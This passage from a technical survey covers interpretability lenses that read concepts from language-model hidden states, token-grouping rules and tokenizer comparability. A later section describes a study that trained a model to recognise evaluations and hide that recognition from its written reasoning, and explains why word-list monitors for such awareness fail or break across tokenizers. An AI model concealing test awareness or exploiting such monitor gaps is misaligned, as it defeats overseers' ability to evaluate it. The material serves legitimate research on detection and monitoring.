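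A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them. The word had been present throughout their training, and they may have learned to ignore it for that reason. Either way, a description that omits a concept is poor evidence that the hidden state lacks it.

### How Concept Lens works

Gong and colleagues' method, *Concept Lens*, uses the model to generate candidate phrases but doesn't rank them by their probability. Their example is a question about the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model should represent "black hole" as an intermediate step. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks `black` eighth.

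The method picks possible first fragments of a concept from the top 100 tokens in the readout. It takes up to 20 each from ranks 1 to 20, 21 to 50 and 51 to 100, so that the search includes lower-ranked tokens. The model then receives the original question, a statement that a model reading the question will think of a concept, and one of these fragments. It completes the phrase in several likely ways, using at most four tokens in all. After removing duplicates, the method keeps up to 25 candidates at each layer.

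Each candidate needs a direction. The method places it in a *carrier prompt*, which asks the model to remember the concept and then continues with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." That sentence is the same for every candidate, and the model reads it after the whole name, when it has already combined the fragments. Differences between hidden states at those positions therefore come from the candidate. The method takes the states $h_t(C)$, subtracts the average state $\mu_t$ at each position, and forms a weighted average:

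$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(h_t(C) - \mu_t)$$

Gong and colleagues use 300 single-token words to set the averages and the weights $\alpha_t$. A position gets more weight when its states agree more closely with those words' J-lens directions.

The carrier prompt gives a direction at one layer, usually late in the network, but the analyst may want to read another. The method uses the lens to translate between them. Let $J_c$ be the lens matrix at the carrier layer and $J_s$ the one at the layer under study. The product $J_c v_C$ is the effect that the direction has on the final state, and the method looks for a direction $v$ at the other layer with nearly the same effect:

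$$v_C^{(s)} = \underset{v}{\arg\min}\;\lVert J_s v - J_c v_C\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$$

The second term prevents very large solutions. Without it, the method would have to amplify any part of the effect that layer $s$ passes on only weakly. If the lens multiplies a component by $\sigma$, the solution keeps a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ of that component. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a component with $\sigma = 1$ keeps 99% of its strength and one with $\sigma = 0.1$ keeps half.

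Finally, the method scores the candidates alongside ordinary tokens. It applies the lens and the final normalization to the hidden state, does the same to each candidate's direction, rescales the candidates and the token rows to the same length, and takes dot products. In the invented example from the first section, the normalized state was (1.4, 0.2), and "crimson" couldn't appear because it wasn't in the vocabulary. If its direction comes out as (0.96, 0.28), which has length one, its score is 1.344 + 0.056 = 1.40. With their rows rescaled to length one, `_red` scores 1.34, `red` 1.16, `_blue` 0.20 and `_the` −0.85, so "crimson" now ranks first. The rescaling also changes how tokens rank against each other, because tokens with long rows lose their advantage. Ranks from Concept Lens therefore aren't comparable with ranks from the plain J-lens.

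The carrier prompt correctly recovered 98.0% to 99.8% of the 500 split words, compared with at most 66.8% for the fragment methods. These were familiar words that are also single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so they are an easier test than rare names would be.

### Replacing the J-lens with the R-lens

Concept Lens can use any lens that has a matrix for each layer, and Gong and colleagues also tried it with the R-lens. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026, *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers*) designed the R-lens because they suspected that the fitting procedure makes the J-lens noisy in early layers. The procedure works backwards from the final layer, so errors can build up by the time it reaches the early ones.

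The R-lens leaves the model's forward computation alone and changes three rules for the backward pass. It treats the number that normalization divides by as a constant, and the nonlinear part of each feed-forward layer's activation function as a fixed multiplier. Where the layer multiplies two quantities, the R-lens splits the effect evenly between them instead of counting it twice.

In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, on the token "sushi", while the J-lens doesn't show it until layer 14. This early readout could reflect only an association between the two words, so Blank and colleagues also deleted the directions for unstated steps in 30 questions. On nearly all models, deleting R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than deleting J-lens directions. The R-lens's readouts were no better than the J-lens's on the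 smallest models tested, but their advantage grew with model size.

The R-lens uses the same unembedding matrix as the J-lens, so it has the same missing tokens. Fitted versions also differ in the amount of data used. The public collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* contains lenses fitted to 25 prompts, while Gong and colleagues fitted their R-lenses to 500 examples for three models and 100 for the two largest.

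### Results on five models

Gong and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to help write 2,400 questions, in pairs about the same property of two different things. Answering each question requires a concept that it doesn't state, whose name takes two to four tokens in every model's tokenizer. About 37% of the concepts are single written words, such as "blackmail", and the rest are phrases.

They counted a question as a success under this measure, called Rank@10, if the concept reached the top ten at any layer in a band they had chosen beforehand for each model. In the table, "proposed" is the percentage of questions for which the correct concept was among the candidates at some layer, and "supplied" is Rank@10 when they added the correct concept to the candidates.

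| Model | J-lens: proposed | J-lens: Rank@10 | J-lens: supplied | R-lens: proposed | R-lens: Rank@10 | R-lens: supplied | Template Lens: Rank@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2 | 44.3 | 91.9 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 95.9 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4 | 37.4 | 90.9 | 60.8 | 52.6 | 90.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6 | 31.5 | 98.8 | 65.6 | 55.7 | 90.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.1 | 23.1 | 80.2 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 90.6 | 21.9 |
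| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.4 | 46.5 | 83.3 | 75.5 | 61.8 | 81.8 | 23.5 |

The average Rank@10 is 36.6% with the J-lens, 54.5% with the R-lens and 21.7% with Template Lens. Random rankings succeed in less than 0.1% of cases, so searching dozens of layers can't explain these results by itself.

Most failures happen before scoring, because the correct concept never becomes a candidate. With the J-lens, this happened for 56% of the questions on average, and for another 7% the concept became a candidate but missed the top ten. With the R-lens, the figures are 38% and 7%. Given the question and the correct first token, the models completed the concept 89.9% of the time, so the usual obstacle is finding that first token. It may rank below 100, or the search, which tries at most 20 of the 50 tokens ranked 51 to 100, may skip it.

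When Gong and colleagues supplied the concept, Rank@10 with the J-lens rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%. These figures suggest that the scoring works well, but they somewhat overstate how well, because the supplied concept competes with the vocabulary and at most 25 other phrases, compared with 38,400 phrases in Template Lens. Even so, Template Lens placed 77% to 91% of the concepts on its list in the top ten, so its low overall score comes mostly from concepts missing from the list.

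The comparison with Oracle Lens is much less informative. Gong and colleagues could test the public version only at layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B, just before the layers where first fragments become readable in that model. The correct concept appeared among ten outputs for 2.2% of the questions with Oracle Lens, 1.1% with Concept Lens using the J-lens, and 2.8% with Concept Lens using the R-lens. All three methods failed on nearly every question, and their order could easily be different at a later layer.

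The table shouldn't be used to rank models either. With the R-lens, Concept Lens succeeds on 61.9% of questions for Llama-3.1-8B and 40.3% for Qwen3.6-27B. When Gong and colleagues let each model propose concepts from the question alone, without a first token from the lens, Llama's rate fell to 41.3% and Qwen's rose to 52.8%. Which model appears to represent more of the concepts therefore depends on how the candidate concepts are proposed.

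The wording of the question can have a similar effect. On a subset of 1,518 questions, Gong and colleagues rephrased the request and added an instruction to give only the answer. When they asked a direct question, Concept Lens with the J-lens succeeded 56% of the time on Gemma-3-12B and 31% on Llama-3.1-8B. When they asked the model to identify the property from a separate description, the success rate was 43% on both models. The rate on Qwen3-14B stayed at or below 4.2% for all three wordings. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-14B may not reliably form the intermediate concept when asked in this way.

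### Whether the phrase comes from the hidden state

Concept Lens gives the model the original question when it asks for candidate concepts. A model that reads about gravity trapping light can suggest "black hole" without any clues from the hidden state. On average, the models proposed the correct concept for 54% of questions from the text alone, compared with 62% with R-lens clues. A candidate's presence on the list is therefore almost no evidence about the hidden state.

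Gong and colleagues reply that the score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to propose the phrase. The method compares the hidden state with a direction taken from the carrier prompt, which doesn't contain the question. They support this with a swap test on pairs of questions where the method had already proposed both correct concepts. They kept the candidates and their directions fixed and replaced one question's hidden state with the other's. At a single layer in each model, Rank@10 was between 60.5% and 87.0% with the question's own hidden state and between 0.7% and 10.1% with the other question's.

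The swap test shows convincingly that the state affects the ranking, but not that the model has inferred the concept. A state that represents gravity and trapped light might lie close to the direction for "black hole" even if the model hasn't inferred that concept. The partner question also usually changes the topic as well as the concept, so a better control would be a second question about gravity and light that doesn't require a black hole. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a model isn't guaranteed to represent the intermediate concept a question implies.

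One of their examples comes closer to that control. They gave Llama-3.1-8B two nearly identical puzzles about ages, one of them contradictory, and its answer to both was that Noor is the youngest. The readout favoured "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one. The topic and the answer are the same in both, so neither explains the difference. However, this is a single chosen pair, and the puzzles differ in wording.

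Whether the R-lens scores add anything to the model's own guess depends on the model. For questions where the model had proposed the correct concept from the text alone, the candidates were ranked either by R-lens score or by their probability as continuations of the text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the R-lens scores put the correct concept in the top ten 98% of the time, against 71% for probability. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 90% and 88%. On Qwen3-14B, probability did better, ranking the correct concept first 33% of the time, against 20% for the R-lens scores.

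Phrases that share a first token are still a weak point. Among 37 pairs of such phrases, Concept Lens ranked the right one higher for both questions in 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model. Scoring only the first token can't separate any of these pairs. Averaging the fragments separated 18 pairs on Llama-3.1-8B, close to Concept Lens's 22, but only 7 on Gemma-3-12B, where Concept Lens separated 26.

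Even a correct readout seldom ranks the correct phrase first. In the swap test, the correct concept came first in 5% to 13% of cases, even with the right state and when ranked only against the other proposed phrases. An analyst should therefore treat the top ten phrases as possibilities.

### Changing the answer by swapping concepts

Gong and colleagues also used the Concept Lens directions for swaps like the one between France and China, this time on the paired questions. They removed the original concept's component from the hidden states at the last 12 positions of the question and added the partner concept's direction at the last few. They counted a swap as clean when the partner's answer entered the top ten and the original answer left it.

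With the J-lens, clean swaps occurred in 15.7% of trials on Qwen3.6-27B, 38% to 44% on the three smaller models, and 59.0% on Llama-3.3-70B. The R-lens gave similar results. Adding a random direction of the same strength produced clean swaps in at most 1.6% of trials.

Removal and addition had different effects. Removing the original concept without adding another pushed the original answer out of the top ten in more than half of the trials, but rarely brought in the partner's answer. This supports the claim that the model was using something along the original direction. The random control is less helpful here because it adds a direction without removing one.

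Template Lens directions produced clean swaps in only 1.4% to 9.8% of trials. The covariance correction may be partly responsible, since a direction that distinguishes phrases well is not necessarily one along which the model stores them. The directions from the carrier prompt are therefore a better choice for interventions.

The experimenters chose the concepts used in the swaps, so the swaps test the directions and not the search. The results also depend on the tokenizer, because the new direction is applied at as many positions as there are tokens in the partner concept's name. If one model's tokenizer splits the name into two tokens and another's splits it into four, the second model receives the direction at twice as many positions. Comparisons of swap rates between model families should hold the number of positions constant.

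### Choosing a method

Gong and colleagues measured compute time for Qwen3.6-27B in hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The preparation times for Concept Lens and Template Lens apply when the analyst already has a J-lens.

| Method | Preparation | Layers covered | Typical time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens | up to 0.1 hours | 52 | 4.4 seconds |
| Template Lens | 20 to 30 hours, plus $1,500 to $2,000 for text generation | 52 | 0.56 seconds |
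| Oracle Lens | 2,000 to 4,000 hours (estimate) | 1 | 5.1 seconds |

The choice of method depends mainly on whether the analyst can name the concept in advance. If so, the analyst can skip the search, and should derive the concept's direction from a carrier prompt and score it alongside close alternatives, including phrases that start with the same fragment. When comparing model families, the analyst should use the same list of phrases for every model, so that a failure to propose a phrase isn't mistaken for a difference between the models. Template Lens is worth preparing if the list is long and stable and there are many transcripts to scan.

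If the analyst can't name the concept, Concept Lens or a free-text reader can suggest one. The suggestion is a hypothesis that needs testing on matched prompts that share the topic but not the concept. Claiming that the model uses the concept also requires an intervention. An open search that returns nothing doesn't show that the concept is absent. The first fragment is good enough for a quick screen if the analyst also counts how often it appears in text without the concept.

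## Grouping spellings, synonyms and senses of a word

A concept that has its own token usually has more than one. A common word may have a dozen entries in the vocabulary, some of which also have other meanings. An analyst therefore has to choose which tokens count as evidence for the concept (the *target set*) and how to combine their scores into one number. Either choice can change which of two models appears to favour the concept more.

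### Many tokens for a word, many senses for a token

For example, *Sparse Readout Prism* subtracts the row for `_insect` from the row for `_bug` in Qwen3.5-2B and ranks the rest of the vocabulary by how strongly each row aligns with the difference, in either direction. Ten of the first twelve tokens are other forms of "bug": `_Bug`, `bug`, `Bug`, `_bugs`, `_BUG`, `BUG`, `bugs`, `_buggy`, `_Bugs`, and a form with a literal underscore, which programmers use in variable names. The other two are `_insects` and a Chinese word for insect. Words that help explain the meaning, such as "glitch" and "flaw", rank just below these, with about half the alignment of the leading tokens. With "error" in place of "insect", the first thirty tokens are all forms or translations of "bug" or "error".

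Tokens for the same word that differ in a leading space, capitals or an ending are *surface variants*. Translations are not surface variants, and whether they belong in the target set depends on the claim being tested. An analyst testing whether a model represents insects should probably count the Chinese token for "insect", but an analyst testing which language the model works in can't.

The opposite problem is that one token can carry several senses. The row for `_bug` is the same whether the sentence is about beetles or software, so a high score for it doesn't show which sense the model is representing. "Virus", "bass" and "memory" are ambiguous in the same way. Capitals sometimes separate two senses, as in "Polish" and "polish" or "March" and "march", so an analyst who merges such pairs as variants of one word will mix up two words.

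### Splitting Paris four ways

In an invented example, two models are compared at the same layer on the same question. Model A's vocabulary has four forms of "Paris", and model B's has one. The probability not on these forms is spread thinly over other tokens.

| Token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| `_Paris` | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| `Paris` | 0.10 | not in vocabulary |
| `_paris` | 0.05 | not in vocabulary |
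| `PARIS` | 0.03 | not in vocabulary |
| All forms of Paris | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| `_London` | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The top token is `_London` in model A and `_Paris` in model B, although each city has the same total probability in both models. As with "red" in the first section, the extra spellings can also make the word seem to appear at a later layer.

Variants of other words can also lower the target word's rank. Suppose the lens ranks Paris, London, Madrid and Rome highest, in that order, and the analyst is looking for Rome. With one token per city, Rome comes fourth. If the vocabulary has four forms of Paris, four of London and two of Madrid, and all ten score above `_Rome`, then Rome comes eleventh and drops off a top-ten list. Grouping only the forms of Rome won't bring it back, because the forms of the other cities still fill the top ten. The analyst has to group the forms of every word before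 counting ranks. Many success rates in the lens literature are based on appearances in the top ten, so they can differ between tokenizers for this reason alone.

### Five rules and their biases

The most natural remedy is to add up the probabilities of the variants. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) did this with models' final outputs. They told GPT-4o that a bag held 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones and asked for the colour of a marble drawn blindly. "Red" should get 50.2%, but the model gave it 99.7%. They summed the probabilities of four forms of each colour word (for example, "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space). They call the approach imperfect because a sentence can continue grammatically in many other ways.

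Summing favours words with more variants, though this matters mainly when the scores are mostly noise. If a lens gives every token about 0.0001 in an early layer, a word with eight forms gets 0.0008 and a word with two gets 0.0002, so the first looks four times as strong only because it has more forms. In a late layer, where one or two forms hold most of the probability, a few extra forms hardly change the total. Lovering and colleagues also checked the total probability of the options. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B put only 38% on the two colours, against 80% for the version trained to follow instructions. The same check would also be useful with a lens, since a two-to-one lead for Paris over London means little if the two share 1% of the distribution.

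Taking the largest value instead avoids most or all of the reward for extra variants. Bersia and Gaintseva used this rule to score the secret words in their activation oracles' answers. Qwen3-8B has two tokens for each word, with and without a leading space. The form without a space is natural just after an opening quotation mark and the other form in the middle of a sentence, so they took the larger probability and the better rank. This rule is sensible when the context calls for one form, but it understates the word when the probability is split between forms. In model A, it gives Paris 0.12, which places it behind London. For their logit-lens tests, they reported the ranks of both forms separately, which takes more space but leaves out neither form.

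The sum and the maximum are rules for combining scores after the analyst has chosen the tokens. The other three rules determine which tokens to choose, and analysts usually add up the scores of those tokens.

One method is to look for the word anywhere in a string, ignoring case. Bersia and Gaintseva applied it to the text that their oracles wrote, not to lens tokens. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the secret word, so "leafy" counted for "leaf" and "books" for "book". This catches inflections without a list of them. On a vocabulary of a hundred thousand strings, it would also match many unrelated words, because "flagrant" contains "flag", "honeymoon" contains "moon", and "comparison" contains "paris". Requiring the whole token to match, apart from spaces and capitals, avoids these false matches but misses the inflections.

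Another method is to count every token that can begin the word. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another and measured how this changed its completions for 870 ordered pairs of words. For each word, they took the lower-case and capitalized forms, with and without a leading space, found the first token of each form, and added the probabilities of the distinct tokens. If all four forms are single tokens, this equals a sum over variants. If the tokenizer splits a form, the sum also counts every other word that starts with the same first token. Goworek and Dubossarsky accurately describe their measure as the probability that the next token begins one of the forms, which is a weaker claim than saying the model is about to write the word.

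The last rule adds synonyms and related words. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, scored hidden states by the probability that a J-lens gave to a list of words about evaluation. Such a list can detect a concept that has no standard name, but the score depends on which words the researchers chose. It also favours concepts with many synonyms, much as a sum over variants favours words with many spellings.

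To see how much the rules can differ, suppose model A's readout also contains `_Parisian` at 0.02, `_comparison` at 0.04, `_France` at 0.05 and the fragment `par` at 0.06. Suppose also that its tokenizer splits lower-case "paris" without a leading space into `par` and `is`.

| Rule for Paris | Tokens admitted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest form | `_Paris` | 0.12 |
| Sum over forms | the four forms of Paris | 0.30 |
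| First tokens of four standard forms | `_Paris`, `Paris`, `_paris`, `par` | 0.33 |
| Sum with a related word | the four forms and `_France` | 0.35 |
| Any string containing "paris" | the four forms, `_Parisian`, `_comparison` | 0.36 |

The hidden state is the same in every row, but the score triples from the first row to the last, and only the first row ranks Paris below London. For most comparisons of probability, summing over a written list of surface variants seems the best default, because the list is easy to check and the sum's main bias is small where the readout is clear. The first-token score is close to that sum here only because `par` happened to have a low probability.

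### Why raw scores shouldn't be summed

Adding probabilities makes sense because a model generates one token at a time. The next token can't be both `_Paris` and `PARIS`, so the probability of getting either one is the sum of their probabilities. No token is generated at an intermediate layer, but the softmax still divides a total of one among the tokens, and the sum is the group's share.

Logits, the scores before the softmax, can't usefully be added this way, because the resulting ranking can change even when the probabilities don't. Suppose that four forms of Paris have logits of 2, 1, 1 and 0, and `_London` has a logit of 3. The Paris logits add up to 4, so Paris is ahead. Subtracting 10 from every logit in the vocabulary leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. But the Paris sum is now −36 and the London logit is −7, so London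 is ahead.

The equations in *Sparse Readout Prism* show that every token's score contains the same offset, the dot product of the state with the average row of the unembedding matrix. Subtracting a single score from a sum of four therefore leaves three copies of the offset in the result. The offset cancels only if the weights in a comparison add up to zero, as they do when the analyst subtracts one token's score from another's or one group's average from another's. The paper subtracts group averages to compare answers such as "unknown" and "unclear" with colour words.

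An average has its own drawback, since adding a rare variant with a low score pulls the group down. To stay with logits but get the same ordering as summed probabilities, the analyst can take the exponential of each logit, add them, and take the logarithm of the total:

$$s_{\text{group}} = \log \sum_{v \in \text{group}} e^{s_v}$$

For Paris this gives 2.63, which is below London's 3, so London is more probable and the sum of logits had the order wrong. Summing cosine similarities, which measure the angle between two vectors, is also misleading. The rows for `_bug` and `_Bug` have much in common, so summing their similarities with a hidden state mostly counts the same agreement twice.

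### When one word begins another

A whole-word token can still be the start of a longer word. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, studied what this does to the probabilities of words. Their interest was in human reading times, which researchers try to predict from how probable a model finds each word. The usual method multiplies the probabilities of a word's tokens. GPT-2 receives "matron" as `_mat` and `ron`, so

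$$P(\text{matron}) = P(\texttt{\_mat}) \times P(\texttt{ron} \mid \texttt{\_mat})$$

When "matron" is split into `_mat` and a second token, its probability is the probability of `_mat` times the probability of the second token given `_mat`. The second factor can't exceed one, so "matron" never gets a higher probability than "mat", even after "I was a", where "mat" makes little sense. This happens because the tokenizer puts the space at the start of the next token, so `_mat` alone doesn't determine whether the word is over.

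Oh and Schuler use an extreme case to prove that the method can produce word probabilities that sum to more than one. If the model assigns probability one to `_mat` and then to `ron`, "mat" and "matron" each have a probability of one, and the total is two. In a milder, invented case, the model assigns 0.6 to `_mat` and 0.4 to `_cat`, and after `_mat` it assigns 0.9 to `ron` and 0.1 to starting a new word. The method then gives "mat" 0.6, "cat" 0.4 and "matron" 0.54, which sum to 1.54.

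| Word | Usual method | Chance that a space follows | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| matron | 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |
| cat | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.54 | | 1.00 |

The correction moves each space from the front of a word to the end of the word before it:

$$P_{\text{corrected}}(w) = P(w) \times \frac{P(\text{space next} \mid \text{text up to and including } w)}{P(\text{space next} \mid \text{text before } w)}$$

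"Space next" means that the next token begins with a space. The numerator includes the probability that the word ends where it does. Dividing by the denominator removes the probability of the space before the word, which the previous word's probability already includes. In the example, the denominator is one because the only options, `_mat` and `_cat`, both begin with a space. The method needs no change to the model.

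The correction changes results. Oh and Schuler applied it to GPT-2 models' predictions for sentences that lead readers into a wrong first interpretation. It lowered the predicted slowdown on the two words after the point where the sentence becomes clear, and the change was statistically significant in all comparisons but one. In a second experiment, the corrected probabilities fitted reading times less well than the uncorrected ones. Pimentel and Meister, who proposed the same correction independently, found that it slightly improved the fit on the same texts. This disagreement doesn't affect the proof, because the proof relies only on arithmetic.

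The same ambiguity affects logit-lens readouts, though the proof mostly doesn't apply to them. The score for `_mat` in a readout counts toward "mat", "matron" and any other word that starts that way, so at the final layer it is an upper limit on the probability of "mat" as a complete word. But the probabilities of all tokens in one readout add up to one, so no sum over different tokens can exceed one. The total can exceed one only when an analyst multiplies probabilities across positions or counts one token for two words. First-token matching counts `_mat` for both "mat" and "matron", so in the example it gives 0.6 to each and 0.4 to "cat", for a total of 1.6.

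The correction doesn't transfer to intermediate layers. It needs the probability that a space follows `_mat`, which the analyst can only get by feeding `_mat` to the model and running it again. The new run produces a hidden state at a new position, and because that state has received `_mat` as input, it can't be used to read the original state. The analyst can instead list the longer words that begin with each target token and check whether any of them fit the prompt.

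### Grouping by shared features

All these rules take tokens as the smallest unit. *Sparse Readout Prism* splits the rows of the unembedding matrix into smaller parts, called features, which many tokens can share. It learns them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each input from a few entries in a learned dictionary. For token $v$ with row $w_v$,

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\, d_i + r_v$$

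$\mu$ is the average row, each $d_i$ is a feature direction, $z_{v,i}$ is the amount of that feature in the row, and $r_v$ is what the dictionary does not capture. For Qwen3.5-2B the dictionary has 65,536 directions, and each row uses at most 256 of them. Training also penalizes errors in the top token's score, because a small error in a row can cause a large error in a logit.

A token's score is the dot product of its row and the state that the lens passes to the matrix, so it splits into features in the same way as the row. Each feature contributes $z_{v,i}$ times the dot product of its direction and the state. In the invented example from the first section, the rows were (1, 0.5) for `_red` and (1, −0.5) for `red`, and the normalized state was (1.4, 0.2). If we treat the first coordinate as a feature for redness and the second as a feature for a leading space, and ignore the average row,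 redness contributes 1.4 to both tokens. The leading space contributes 0.1 to `_red` and −0.1 to `red`, which gives the same scores as before, 1.5 and 1.3. The analyst can read what the two spellings share from the redness feature, without adding anything up.

The paper's example is the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect", which makes it about 700 million times as probable. The features contribute 20.43 to this difference and the remainder contributes −0.06. The leading features concern software faults. One of them has its largest weights in the rows for "defect", "flaw", "fault" and "bug" and for the Chinese and Russian words for defect, so it groups synonyms and translations without an analyst having to list them. After "The child watched a tiny crawling", features for mosquitoes and bees support "bug" instead. The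 row for "bug" is the same in both sentences, but the state aligns with different parts of it.

To measure how well the features reproduce actual scores, *Sparse Readout Prism* counts a difference between two logits, or between a logit and a group average, as covered if the rebuilt difference has the right sign and is off by less than half. The table compares its coverage with that of the best of six simpler methods, such as rebuilding the difference from the 128 nearest rows.

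| Model | Coverage (%) | Best simpler method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 75.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 78.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.2 | 63.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 77.7 | 64.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.6 | 57.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 75.1 | 62.4 |

The method clearly outperforms simpler ones in every model, but roughly a quarter of the differences remain uncovered. Many of these are near ties, because the average error is about 0.7 logits regardless of the size of the true difference. Coverage therefore rises from 23% for the smallest differences to 97% for the largest. In model A, `_London` at 0.20 leads `_Paris` at 0.12 by only 0.51 logits, so a method with this average error can't reliably determine which is ahead. The coverage tests also used states from the end of the network, and accuracy could differ at the intermediate layers, where people most want a lens.

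The method does better at telling senses apart. The test used 20 ambiguous words in sentences with labelled senses. It represented each sense by the eight features whose contributions stood out most in training sentences, then assigned each new sentence to the sense whose features contributed most. Accuracy, averaged over senses, was 89.9% on Qwen3.5-2B, 92.3% on Qwen3.5-9B and 79.8% on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, against about 41% when the training labels were shuffled. A simple classifier with access to the whole state was more accurate, at 92% to 97%, so the features are useful mainly because a person can read them. The word itself often ranked low, with a median rank of 174 on Qwen3.5-2B, so the features could identify a word's sense even when the word would not have appeared in a top-ten list.

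Some failures are more serious than near ties. On Gemma-4-E2B, the rebuilt rows capture 83% of the variance in the originals, but replacing the real matrix with them keeps the same top token in only 33% of cases. A good fit to the rows therefore doesn't guarantee a good fit to the readout. The explanations are also long. In a typical case, it takes between 65 and 107 features, depending on the model, to account for 80% of the contributions. Some of the features are about spelling. Of the eleven the paper examined for "bug", three describe the form of a token, such as a single capital letter after a space.

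Features also vary between training runs, so a group's exact membership depends partly on the run. A new dictionary recovered 72% to 75% of the related tokens that two earlier dictionaries had agreed on, compared with 43% to 49% for a nearest-neighbour method.

Comparing model families is harder because each model needs its own dictionary, which takes roughly 6 to 12 hours on one graphics processor, and a feature for software faults in Qwen has no built-in counterpart in Llama. An analyst would have to match the two features by their top tokens, which reintroduces the vocabulary differences that the features were meant to avoid. Within one model, though, the features can connect readouts that show different words, and the paper uses them this way to compare lenses fitted on different languages.

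### Moving a word list to another tokenizer

Grouping matters most in practice when a developer monitors a model for a topic. Donnelly and colleagues wanted to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, even when it doesn't say so in its written reasoning. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, and to leave such thoughts out of its reasoning. This gave them labels to check their detection method against. They then scored the hidden states before the sign with a J-lens fitted to the original model, using separate lists of tokens for evaluation, ordinary deployment, and a control.

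None of the 22 versions of the score tried, including one that subtracts the deployment list from the evaluation list, reliably recovered the answer key. The word lists probably aren't the only reason, because linear probes and activation oracles, which don't depend on a list of tokens, also failed. Even a list that worked would have worked only for Qwen3.5's vocabulary.

The token IDs can't be reused with another vocabulary, where the same numbers stand for different strings. Looking up the words again is better, but some of them will have no single token. In the word-sense test in *Sparse Readout Prism*, all 20 words are single tokens in the two Qwen models, but only 13 are in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Dropping the other seven cut the number of test sentences from 33,566 to 16,785. The 79.8% accuracy on that model therefore comes from a different set of words, and the gap to Qwen's 92.3% isn't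 a clean comparison of the models. These were ordinary words, and a list of technical terms about testing or sabotage could easily shrink more.

Suppose a monitor adds up the probabilities of twelve tokens, all forms of "test", "fake", "fictional", "sandbox" and "benchmark", and raises an alarm at 0.006. During a test that the model recognizes, the tokens average 0.001 each, so the total is 0.012 and the monitor raises an alarm. Another model family's vocabulary has only five of the twelve tokens. At the same average, the total is 0.005, so the monitor does not raise an alarm, although the second model may recognize tests just as often.

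Subtracting a second list's score doesn't necessarily help. If the score is the natural logarithm of a list's total probability and the evaluation list loses half of that total, its score drops by 0.69 at every position. The difference between the two scores stays the same only if the deployment list loses the same share.

Lists can also gain unwanted tokens when they are moved to a new vocabulary. A script that searches the new vocabulary for strings containing "test" will also match "latest", "contest", "protest" and "testimony", and a larger vocabulary will usually contain more such matches. A script that falls back on first tokens may replace "sandbox" with `_sand`, which can cause false alarms on text about beaches. These additions are harder to notice than losses because the monitor still produces alarms and appears to be working.

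A developer can avoid most of this by storing the list as concepts and words, then rebuilding it for each tokenizer and recording which words drop out and which tokens are added. The developer also needs to reset the threshold using ordinary text from the new model. For words that no longer have a token, a direction from a carrier prompt can replace the missing row, but its score is a similarity rather than a probability, so it needs its own threshold.

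## Choosing words and measures that can be compared across model families

Rebuilding a word list for a second tokenizer lets researchers test both models on the same concepts. The readouts still have to come from matching places in the text, and the measures have to be comparable across the two vocabularies. Open models have vocabularies of about 32,000 to more than 250,000 tokens, a difference large enough to shift several standard measures even when the hidden states match.

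### How tokenizers differ between families

Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text Compression*, describe six tokenizers, most of which several model families share.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Coverage | Some models that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 32,000 | mainly English | Llama, Llama 2, OpenELM |
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | mainly English | GPT-2, GPT-3, OPT |
| GPT-NeoX | 50,000 | mainly English | GPT-NeoX, Pythia, OLMo |
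| Falcon | 65,000 | mainly English | Falcon |
| Tiktoken | 100,000 | multilingual | GPT-4; Llama 3 extends it |
| Aya 23 | 256,000 | 23 major languages | Aya 23 |

Tokenizers can change within a model family and be shared across families. Meta's Llama 2 and Apple's OpenELM use the same tokenizer, so comparing them holds the vocabulary fixed. Comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3 does not, because Llama 3 uses a different tokenizer. OLMo also switched between generations, from GPT-NeoX's tokenizer to one based on GPT-4's. The newer Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have larger vocabularies than Llama 3, with roughly 150,000 and 260,000 entries respectively.

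Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) examines how they split the numbers from 1 to 1,000. The tokenizers of Microsoft's Phi-4 models group up to three digits, so every number up to 999 is one token. Others make each digit a separate token. If a hidden state represents 482, a lens on Phi-4 could show `482`, but a lens on a digit-splitting model could show at best `4`, which is also the first token of 40 and 4,000.

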